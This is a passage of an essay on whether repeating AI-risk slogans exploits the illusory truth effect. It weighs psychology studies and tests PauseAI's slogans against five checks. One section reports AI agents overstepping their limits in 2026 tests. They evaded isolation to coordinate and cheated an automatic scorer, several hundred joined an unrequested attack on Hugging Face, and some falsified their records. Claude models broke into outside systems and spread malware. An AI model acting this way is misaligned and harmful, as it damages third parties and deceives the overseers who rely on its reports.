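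One of Levy's examples is a study of lung specialists who read about a patient. When nobody had ordered a scan, 54 per cent ordered one, so 46 per cent presumably saw no need for it. But when the specialists read that an emergency doctor had already ordered the scan, only 29 per cent cancelled it. The researchers attributed the difference to an irrational bias. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence that the scan is worth doing.

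A slogan might work the same way. A commuter who sees a warning every day learns that someone thinks it is worth repeating, and may reasonably take it a little more seriously. But the specialists would have no more reason to keep the scan if the emergency doctor had clicked the order button nine times instead of once.

Levy accepts that the way a choice is presented can also give people bad reasons, which undermine autonomy much as lies do. On this view, a campaign should ask whether a slogan's familiarity is a good reason to believe it, which is a separate question from whether the slogan is true.

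Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, raises the opposing worry that a nudge may make a person less able to reason well, because it triggers their disposition to decide by a particular rule of thumb. Repeated slogans seem to fit this description better than Levy's, because listeners can't tell how much of their confidence comes from familiarity.

Replying to critics of the book *Bad Beliefs*, Levy maintains that even bad beliefs are to an important extent rational. If so, listeners who come to believe a repeated falsehood may have made no mistake in reasoning, and the person who repeated it bears more of the responsibility.

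### Why a true belief can be fragile

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a guide with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa gets people there as well as a guide who knows the way. But he adds that correct opinions tend not to last unless people work out the reasons for them.

A belief based only on familiarity has no such reasons to support it. If the campaign had repeated the opposite claim just as often, the same method would have supported that claim instead. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, repetition made both scientists' and sceptics' claims seem truer to supporters of climate science. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites earlier findings that repetition works even for claims that contradict what people know. So a commuter who believes that AI could kill everyone only because of a poster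 has no reason to reject next month's poster if it says that AI is perfectly safe.

Familiarity can even count against a claim. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, found that repetition made statements seem truer when people judged their truth, but more like fake news when people judged whether they were fake news. An opponent who got people to ask whether AI warnings were fake might therefore benefit from the warnings' earlier publicity.

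How much this matters depends on what a campaign needs. Someone who washes their hands only because the advice sounds familiar is still protected that day. A pause on AI would need public support for years while companies argued against it, so a campaign for one has a practical reason to give people more than a familiar phrase.

### Planted evidence and stuffed ballot boxes

Suppose a police officer plants a stolen watch in the home of a guilty burglar. The court reaches the right verdict, but the officer has still acted wrongly, and would have done something even worse if the suspect had been innocent. This case supports the view that a campaign's claim must be true, but that its truth isn't enough to make the campaign acceptable. Spreading a falsehood misinforms people however openly the campaign argues for it, and even a true claim should be spread in a way that gives people a fair chance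 to reach it themselves.

A rule that people may repeat only true claims would condemn honest mistakes. A doctor who repeated the best available medical advice would have acted wrongly if later research overturned it, which seems too harsh. Nobody repeating a forecast could tell at the time whether they were following the rule.

Someone who thinks the method itself is wrong can avoid this problem by judging it without considering whether the claim is true. Election officials may not stuff a ballot box even for the better candidate, partly because voters who disagree about the candidates need a rule they can all accept. People who disagree about AI also need rules for public debate, and a rule that only the side that is right may exploit familiarity would not help, since each side thinks it is right. The listener also has a similar complaint whether the claim is true or false, because the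 campaigner tried to produce a belief without offering a reason for it.

Ballot-stuffing is much worse than putting up too many posters, though, and every campaign makes its message familiar to some extent. If truth is irrelevant, it is also unclear why Unkelbach and Speckmann should have left out false statements. A defender of this view can reply that repeating a falsehood involves two wrongs, the method and the misinformation, so truth affects how bad the whole act is without making the method acceptable.

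That reply seems right. It also brings this position closer to the view that truth is necessary. Under both, it would be wrong for a campaign to deliberately rely on familiarity to spread a true claim, provided that a fair method rules out such reliance. The two positions still differ on a campaigner who argues openly for a claim that turns out to be false.

### What the speaker had reason to believe

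The remaining position is that we should judge campaigners by the evidence they had when they spoke. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain has not misled the public just because the day stays dry. Forecasts about superintelligence need this standard even more, because nobody can check them in advance.

PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points* pairs some of its key messages with a "credibility anchor", evidence that a spokesperson can cite. One anchor is that surveys consistently show most AI researchers expect transformative AI within a decade. This fits poorly with AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which researchers' combined forecast did not reach an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task until 2047. "Transformative" could mean something less than that, and many researchers have probably shortened their forecasts since. But a volunteer can at least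 check a claim about surveys now.

Campaigners hear their slogans more often than anyone else, so some of their certainty may come from familiarity that they mistake for evidence. This makes it harder to judge them by how well justified their beliefs are.

Experts can make a related mistake by repeating a claim with more confidence than its source supports, even when they have no wish to mislead anyone. Riesthuis and Woods found that about 55 articles cited a 1989 study as evidence that repetition makes opinions seem truer. But the relevant test in that study fell short of statistical significance, and the researchers had reported no separate test for opinions.

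### When belief passes the evidence

Good evidence justifies only a certain degree of confidence. Suppose a campaigner is 70 per cent sure of a claim and the audience is 50 per cent sure. The campaigner wants the audience's belief to be as accurate as possible and measures accuracy by squared error, a standard way to score forecasts in which lower is better. Someone who gives the claim a 60 per cent chance gets an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it is true and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is false.

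The campaigner doesn't know whether the claim is true, so weights the two results by 70 and 30 per cent. If b is the probability that the audience gives the claim, then:

expected error = 0.7 × (1 − b)² + 0.3 × b²

| Audience's belief | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

By the campaigner's own estimate, repetition helps the audience until their confidence in the claim reaches 70 per cent and harms them after that. At 90 per cent they are no better off than at the start, and at 100 per cent they are worse off, even though the campaigner thinks the claim is probably true.

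This result depends on squaring the error. If error were the plain distance between belief and truth, the expected error would keep falling as belief rose to 100 per cent, so the campaigner could justify making people certain. But by that measure the campaigner should also be certain, on evidence that supports only 70 per cent, which is a good reason to reject it.

Hassan and Barber's second experiment gives a rough idea of whether repetition could push people too far. If their six-point truth scale ran from 0 to 100 per cent, new statements would start at 53 per cent and rise to 65 after one exposure, 76 after nine and 77 after 27. These figures are only illustrative, because a truth rating isn't really a probability. By these figures, the campaigner should stop somewhere between the first and ninth exposure, but even 27 exposures would leave the audience better off than none.

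A less confident campaigner can raise the audience's estimate by much less before it ends up further from the campaigner's own than it began. Suppose a marcher accepts the 14 per cent average that PauseAI quotes from AI researchers, and the audience starts at 5 per cent. Pushing the audience's estimate above 23 per cent would leave it further from 14 than it was at the start, and the chant that everyone dies suggests a number much higher than 23.

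A slogan also reaches people who start from different beliefs. Suppose a month of posters adds ten percentage points to everyone's belief. For the campaigner who is 70 per cent sure, moving one person from 50 to 60 does exactly as much good as moving another from 80 to 90 does harm. A campaign's own supporters hear its slogans most often, and many of them are probably past 70 already.

People may not notice when they are overconfident. *The illusory certainty*, which combined three experiments with 247 people, found that repetition made participants more confident in their judgments ten minutes later, whether or not the statements were true. Better evidence doesn't necessarily correct this. Speckmann (2022), in *Investigating Meaningful Consequences as an Attenuation Strategy for the Truth Effect*, reports experiments in which participants received advice and could earn money for correct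 answers. High rewards made them more likely to follow advice that was always right, but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. When participants had to ask for advice, they generally didn't, even with high rewards.

### When both sides repeat

Opponents of AI risk campaigns can make the same calculation. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a column from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls concerns about AI overblown and warns that a restrictive law in one American state could hold back development everywhere. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that AI executives talk about extinction to draw attention away from the harm their products do now.

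Suppose one campaign is 70 per cent sure that a claim is true and another is 70 per cent sure that it is false. Each would reason that repeating its slogan helps the public. Suppose also that equal volumes cancel out, and that each time one side doubles its volume relative to the other, public belief moves four points its way. If belief in the claim starts at 50 per cent and one side repeats its slogan eight times as often as the other, that is three doublings, so belief moves 12 points. It ends at 62 per cent if the claim's supporters are louder and 38 per cent if its opponents are, whether or not the claim is true.

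Udry and Barber (2024) note in *The illusory truth effect* that repetition makes people more willing to share headlines, so a campaign that pays to repeat its message more often than its opponents could also get people to spread it for free. Some AI risk groups already reach large audiences. ControlAI says its content has had more than 150 million views, though the biggest AI companies could easily outspend it.

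Unkelbach and Speckmann tested no false statements, but they suspected that falsehoods have a further advantage, because people are less likely to have heard a particular falsehood before and new claims seem to gain more from repetition. If they are right, a new reassurance or warning about AI could gain more from each showing than a warning that everybody has heard.

A campaigner might reply that refusing to repeat slogans would let opponents influence the public unopposed. The squared-error example partly supports this. If opponents lower the public's confidence in the claim from 50 to 40 per cent, the expected error rises from 0.25 to 0.30 by the campaigner's estimate, and enough repetition to restore 50 per cent would bring it back to 0.25.

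However, the opponents can make the same argument. If both sides act on it, they will spend more and more money to keep the public at 50 per cent, and nobody will have learned anything about AI. The contest also harms listeners who didn't start it, so one side's conduct towards them doesn't excuse the other's.

The reply also assumes that a campaign must either exploit familiarity or keep quiet, when it could repeat its reasons as well as its conclusion. Scott Alexander's blog post *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017) calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. Debate gives the truth some advantage that familiarity alone does not, even though money can pay for better speakers and clever people can defend false claims. Campaigners who think they are right and have less money than their opponents should therefore want the argument to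 count for as much as possible.

### The 2026 break-ins as evidence

The evidence for a slogan can change while its words stay the same. The statement that people could catch Covid-19 from contaminated surfaces sounded urgent in April 2020. A year later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention concluded that this risk was low. The statement was still true, because it claimed only that infection was possible, but it had become a much weaker reason to disinfect the shopping.

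The evidence for one of PauseAI's messages has grown stronger. *Communication Strategy* says of AI models that "we can't properly control their behavior". In 2023, a volunteer could support this with examples of chatbots that had insulted or threatened users. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into the computers of several outside organisations.

The largest break-in began with a hacking test at OpenAI in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. Some had been given impossible tasks by accident, and they worked together on ways to cheat the automatic scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised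 that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

METR also found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the agents' records it evaluated. Its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so these figures are approximate. The main finding, that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack nobody had asked for, is much less in doubt.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The company first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because a mistake had connected the models to the internet and they appeared to think they were in a simulation. But in September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted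 evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. So someone relying on Anthropic's July report had a weaker case for PauseAI's message than someone relying on the September report, although the message and the incidents were the same.

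An example with invented numbers shows why the break-ins support the claim about control more than the forecast of extinction. Suppose they had a 45 per cent chance of happening if developers can't properly control today's AI, and a 5 per cent chance if they can. Suppose a listener also starts with a 10 per cent belief that superintelligence would kill everyone. If that forecast is true, the listener thinks it 90 per cent likely that developers lack control today. If it is false, the figure is 60 per cent, because developers could lack control now and gain it later. The chance of the break-ins is then:

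- if the forecast is true: 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.41
- if the forecast is false: 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.29

| Claim | Before the break-ins | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't properly control today's AI | 63% | 94% |
| Superintelligence would kill everyone | 10% | 14% |

The likelihood ratio is 9 for the claim about control and about 1.4 for the forecast. With other numbers, the ratio for the forecast could be higher, but it couldn't exceed the ratio for control if the break-ins are evidence about extinction only through what they show about control.

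Some people would reject that condition. An investigator who worked on the METR report calls the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. To defeat humanity, an AI would probably need to be able to cooperate secretly on a large scale and falsify records. The agents' narrow motive isn't entirely reassuring either, because Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast doesn't depend on malice, and an agent that attacks a company to improve its test score is a mild example of an AI pursuing its aims at people's expense.

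But most of the forecast concerns things these incidents couldn't test, such as whether developers will learn to control more capable systems and whether a superintelligence would have any reason to kill everyone. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, or that they tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done. Some campaigners separate the two claims themselves. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, focuses on evidence about present technology.

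Even the claim about control needs some qualification. Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards that its released models have, and judged that the classifiers on one of those models would have blocked the three main incidents. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. If that rate keeps falling, PauseAI may have to weaken its message, but people who believe the message only because it is familiar would have no reason to change their minds.

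## Ways to repeat a claim without exploiting familiarity

Repeated slogans inevitably become familiar, but a campaign has some control over how people first encounter a claim and what accompanies it. Psychologists have tested several ways to weaken the illusory truth effect, mostly to protect people from misinformation. A campaign could apply these methods to its own messages, so that people believe them for reasons they can later reconsider.

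### Asking whether a claim is true

The simplest method is to ask people whether they believe a claim when they first see it. Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an average effect of 0.10 when participants had judged the truth of the statements at first exposure, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task and 0.47 when they had only read or listened.

Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, tested this effect with claims about invented brands. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 product statements. Some were labelled as advertising, some as the results of scientific studies, and the rest had no label. One group saw mostly advertising and the other mostly studies. After about a minute of arithmetic, participants rated these statements and 60 new ones. Both groups rated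 the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, by about the same amount. In the second experiment, 519 other people judged the truth of each statement as they first read it, and repetition then made no reliable difference.

It is less clear whether asking people to judge a claim's truth when they first see it works for claims that nobody can check. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh showed 68 students a mix of true statements and false ones, such as that the leopard is the fastest land animal. About half first rated how interesting the statements were, and the others rated how true they were. All the students then rated old and new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). A final quiz showed which falsehoods each student knew enough to reject.

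| What students rated first | Falsehoods they knew enough to reject | Other falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 2.66 new, 2.95 repeated | 3.93 new, 4.07 repeated |
| Truth | 2.44 new, 2.32 repeated | 3.87 new, 4.02 repeated |

Asking people to judge a claim's truth first may reduce the effect of repetition even when they don't know the answer, which matters for superintelligence because nobody knows the answer there. Among students, the method removed the gain in belief from repetition only where they had relevant knowledge. But it also worked for Bell and colleagues' participants, who knew nothing about the invented brands. The meta-analysis suggests the same, because most of its statements were obscure trivia, and an average gain as low as 0.10 would be surprising if the method helped only with well-known facts.

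Bell and colleagues suggest that when people judge whether a statement is true, they mentally tag it "true" or "false" and sometimes recall the tag when they see the statement again. People easily forget such details, but the statement stays familiar for longer. That may be why an earlier study by Nadarevic and Erdfelder found that the illusory truth effect had returned after a week. Ye and colleagues say the benefit of judging a statement lasts up to about two days, although Brashier and colleagues still found a benefit after two days for facts that people knew.

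Asking people to judge whether a claim is true when they first see it removes much of the influence of repetition, at least for a while, but doesn't ensure that they judge well. Someone who decides at first sight that AI will kill everyone may give the same answer later, even if it was wrong.

A volunteer at a street stall could ask "Do you think that's true?" and discuss the answer. At five minutes per conversation, three hours at the stall would reach 36 people, far fewer than would pass a poster. Online, asking people to share a post may also lead them to think about whether it is true, though less strongly than asking them directly. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* compares two earlier experiments on headlines, in which repetition mattered less when people had first rated their willingness to share a headline than when they had first rated how funny it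 was.

Printing a claim as a question takes less effort than holding a conversation. In *“Questioning” the truth effect*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) presented obscure claims to people either as statements or as questions, such as whether the world's largest lithium deposits are in Bolivia. In an experiment with 325 people, the standardised effect of repetition on perceived truth was 1.04 for statements and 0.31 for questions. When 235 people saw a mixture of the two, as they would in a news feed, the effects were 0.31 and 0.16.

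Phrasing claims as questions had little or no effect on how true they seemed to people seeing them for the first time, so it mostly removed the boost that repetition would have added. A campaign that means to rely on reasons should want this. But "Would superintelligence kill everyone?" doesn't make the campaign's position clear, and it is hard for a crowd to chant.

### Warnings

In the meta-analysis, general warnings, such as that some of the statements are false, seem to do little to reduce the illusory truth effect. The average effect was 0.34 in studies that warned people before they first saw the statements and 0.44 in studies that did not, but the difference was not reliable. Warnings just before the final ratings seemed to make no difference (0.38 with a warning, 0.37 without).

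Individual experiments have had better results. In *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) warned participants that half of the statements were false. This lowered the truth ratings of repeated statements but not of new ones. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz also found a smaller effect among people who expected falsehoods. Brashier and colleagues cite that work as showing that a warning halves the effect.

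These experiments deserve more weight on this point than the meta-analysis, because Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether anyone had warned the participants beforehand for 162 of the 366 effect sizes. Some of the studies without a warning may also have asked for truth ratings at first exposure, and a reviewer in *Peer Review File* (2026) pointed out that asking for them implies some statements may be false.

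Jalbert and colleagues note that experimenters often warn participants that some statements will be false, whereas false claims in ordinary life rarely come with a warning. The average laboratory effect may therefore understate repetition's effect on a passer-by who isn't expecting falsehoods.

A campaign speaker could begin by saying that some predictions about AI will be wrong, perhaps including the campaign's own. This warning takes one sentence in a talk but won't fit on a placard. Timing is a bigger problem, because such warnings seem to work only when people first hear a claim, and many people first heard years ago that AI might kill everyone.

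Navarrete and colleagues also found that obscure statements seemed more credible among blatantly true statements than among blatantly false ones, whether or not people had seen the obscure statements before. A leaflet that lists five undisputed facts and then predicts extinction might therefore make the prediction seem more credible than the facts justify. Printing the evidence next to each claim would at least show readers which claims have supporting evidence.

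### Hedges, labels and corrections

Veracity cues (signs of whether a particular statement is true, such as labels, hedges or corrections) had larger effects than general warnings. When the cues at first exposure indicated falsehood, repeated statements on average seemed less true than new ones (−0.18). The average effect of repetition was 0.43 with no cue and 0.70 when cues indicated truth, but this increase was not reliable under every method of filling in missing data.

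Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Supplementary Information*, give separate averages for each type of cue. The number of effect sizes is in brackets.

| Type of cue | Sign of falsehood | Sign of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge or other qualifier ("it is unlikely that", "it is certain that") | 0.01 (10) | 0.16 (7) |
| Reliability of the source | −0.21 (16) | 0.64 (16) |
| "False" or "true" label | 0.27 (5) | −0.60 (1) |
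| Feedback after each judgment | −0.58 (2) | 0.67 (2) |
| Feedback after all the statements | −0.90 (7) | 0.75 (7) |

The numbers are too small for a firm ranking, but clear feedback that a statement was false had the largest effect. This suggests that a campaign should publicly retract a claim it no longer believes, not just stop using it. Signs of truth, such as "scientists agree", also matter because campaigners often add them. If these words make each later repetition more convincing, a campaign should be particularly careful about when it uses them.

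When a hedge cast doubt on a statement, repetition had an average effect of about zero. These results don't show that an honest "could" or "10 per cent" would work the same way. The average is based on few effect sizes (the main article reports seven and the supplement ten), and its confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.29. Repetition also had a low average effect when statements came with phrases that expressed certainty, so the doubt may not have been what weakened the effect.

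The hedges in these studies also differ from those in AI risk claims. "It is unlikely that" signals doubt about what follows. "AI could kill everyone" may lead people who had never considered the possibility to take it more seriously, and "10 per cent" is ten times the estimate of someone who started at 1 per cent. Repetition might make the 10 per cent figure itself seem truer. That would be harmless if people came to believe in a 10 per cent chance, but less so if they remembered only the word "extinction".

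Even strong hedges may not work for long. In *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely*, Stanley, Yang and Marsh (2019) had people read statements with qualifiers and rate them two days later along with new ones. They rated the old statements as truer, even when every qualifier, such as "improbable" or "impossible", had cast doubt on them. If "impossible" has so little lasting effect, "could" probably has no more. A hedge is still worth including because it keeps the sentence accurate, including when journalists quote it, but a campaign shouldn't rely on it to keep people's confidence at the right level.

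### Five checks for a slogan

These findings, together with the problems of copied claims and missing conditions, suggest five questions for a campaigner to ask before repeating a slogan:

- Does the short form keep the claim's conditions and degree of confidence?
- Can a listener easily find the argument and the person who made it?
- Can people see who paid for the message, and which versions of it have the same origin?
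- Does the campaign change the wording when the evidence changes?
- Would the speaker accept the level of belief that the slogan tends to produce?

A campaigner can use these checks without first deciding which account of manipulation is right, because concealment, insincerity and indifference to reasons would each fail at least one of them.

Making the argument easy to find matters more than keeping the message brief. Ye and colleagues found some sign that repetition has a larger effect when people first saw a statement for more than five seconds. A campaign could in theory weaken the effect by showing its claims only for a moment, but nobody can follow the reasons for a claim in that time.

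Disclosing that a message was paid for probably doesn't make it much less persuasive. Bell and colleagues put a bright red "Advertising" label on some of the statements in their first experiment, and it didn't reliably lower people's later ratings, so disclosure also won't protect people much from the effects of familiarity. Its main benefit is showing readers which messages share a funder.

Rewording a slogan may also harm a campaign less than campaigners fear. Paraphrases seem to gain from repetition much as exact copies do, so people who know the old wording should still find the idea familiar. The campaign mainly loses recognition of the phrase and has to print new placards.

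PauseAI's rule that volunteers should emphasise uncertainty helps keep the wording accurate, but a campaign would have to test how people interpret the words. It could show a slogan to 100 strangers and ask how likely they think extinction is. If their answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average would have a margin of error of about six points (1.96 × 30 ÷ √100), small enough to tell 14 per cent from 60. A similar group who hadn't seen the slogan would show how much it had changed people's estimates, and a third group who had seen it every day for a week would show what repetition added.

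None of these experiments measured how far a message spreads, so the costs in the next table are rough judgments.

| Safeguard | Cost in reach | Cost in memorability |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people whether they agree | High, because each conversation takes time | None, and discussion may help people remember |
| Using a question | Low | Moderate |
| Keeping conditions and confidence | Moderate, because editors and marchers will shorten it again | High |
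| Pointing to the argument | Low in print, but a chant has no room | None if the slogan stays the same |
| Naming the funder | Uncertain, because some creators may refuse | Low |
| Changing the wording | Moderate while old copies circulate | High at first |
| Testing what people come to believe | None, unless the test rules out the best slogan | The same |

### The checks applied to five slogans

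Many people see only a campaign's placards, so it makes sense to check the slogan alone first and then ask how far the rest of the campaign makes up for its flaws. A campaign could object that critics should judge its whole output because no placard can contain an argument, which is fair for people who also read the leaflets or visit the website.

| Slogan | Conditions and confidence | Argument and source | Origin and funding | Changes with evidence | Resulting belief |
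|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI is not just a tool" | Nothing missing, but vague | Only with a link or leaflet | Clear on a group's placard | No, almost nothing could refute it | Acceptable to most speakers |
| "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" | Conditions missing, confidence kept | Easy to find in print, less so from a chant | Clear if the writers' names appear | No, the title is fixed | Acceptable only to speakers who are nearly certain |
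| "A 10 per cent chance of extinction" | "More than" and the period missing | Only if it names the researcher | Unclear, because many reports copy one estimate | Yes, if the campaign dates it | Acceptable to speakers whose own estimate is near 10 per cent |
| "Pause AI" | Doesn't say which AI or until when | Easy to find, because PauseAI shares the name | Clear | Yes, if the group says what would end the pause | Depends on the beliefs it implies |
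| "We don't want to die" | Nothing missing | None given | Clear at a march | No need | Depends on what bystanders infer |

The main weakness of "AI is not just a tool" is that no evidence would force a campaign to drop it. "Nobody fully controls what AI does" is also six words long and can be tested, though it may be less catchy. The 2026 break-ins support it, and better methods of control would count against it. Some campaigners might reasonably keep the vague version to start conversations, since it prompts people to ask what else AI is.

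"If anyone builds it with today's methods, everyone dies" restores most of what the book title leaves out. The three extra words ruin the rhythm, though, and marchers would probably drop them. People could reasonably disagree about whether the added accuracy justifies a clumsier slogan while nobody has better methods.

Adding the conditions wouldn't help a marcher who thinks superintelligence would carry a 14 per cent risk of killing everyone, because that marcher doesn't believe the forecast even with its conditions. The marcher could honestly chant "Everyone could die", though it is less striking. The marcher might reply that bystanders hear a chant as an expression of alarm rather than a personal forecast. That may be true, and the test with strangers could check this.

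The statistic needs the most correction. An accurate version would be "Anthropic researcher: over 10 per cent chance AI kills everyone within ten years", which fits on a leaflet but is too long for a chant. Attributing the figure to one researcher may make it less convincing. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) reports that people trust a claim less when the speaker presents the certainty as personal, and "Hubinger thinks" might have the same effect. A campaign should attribute the figure anyway, because it is one person's guess.

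People can also reasonably disagree about whether to use a number at all. A number that nobody calculated can look more precise than it is. But "could" can mean anything from 1 to 99 per cent, so a campaigner who avoids numbers may give people a much less accurate idea of what the researcher thinks.

"Pause AI until it's safe" is five words, within the two to seven that Arnold thought a large audience could take in. It makes clear that the pause would end, though the campaign then has to say who would decide what counts as safe. It still leaves unclear which AI would be paused, so some people may think the group wants to ban chatbots.

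Repeating the demand could also affect beliefs that it never states. *Illusory implications* argues that incidental exposure to a statement can change how true related or implied statements seem, and the same might be true of a demand. A campaigner could object that all political demands leave out their reasons, and that nobody calls "Votes for women" manipulative. That objection seems good as long as the reasons are easy to find.

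The chant "We don't want to die" is accurate, but bystanders may infer that the marchers expect AI to kill them, and a marcher who thinks the risk is small should care about that. Requiring marchers to say how likely the danger is whenever they express fear in public seems too strict, because frightened people seldom have a number in mind. Marchers can avoid most of the problem without changing the chant by handing out leaflets that explain what they are afraid of and why.
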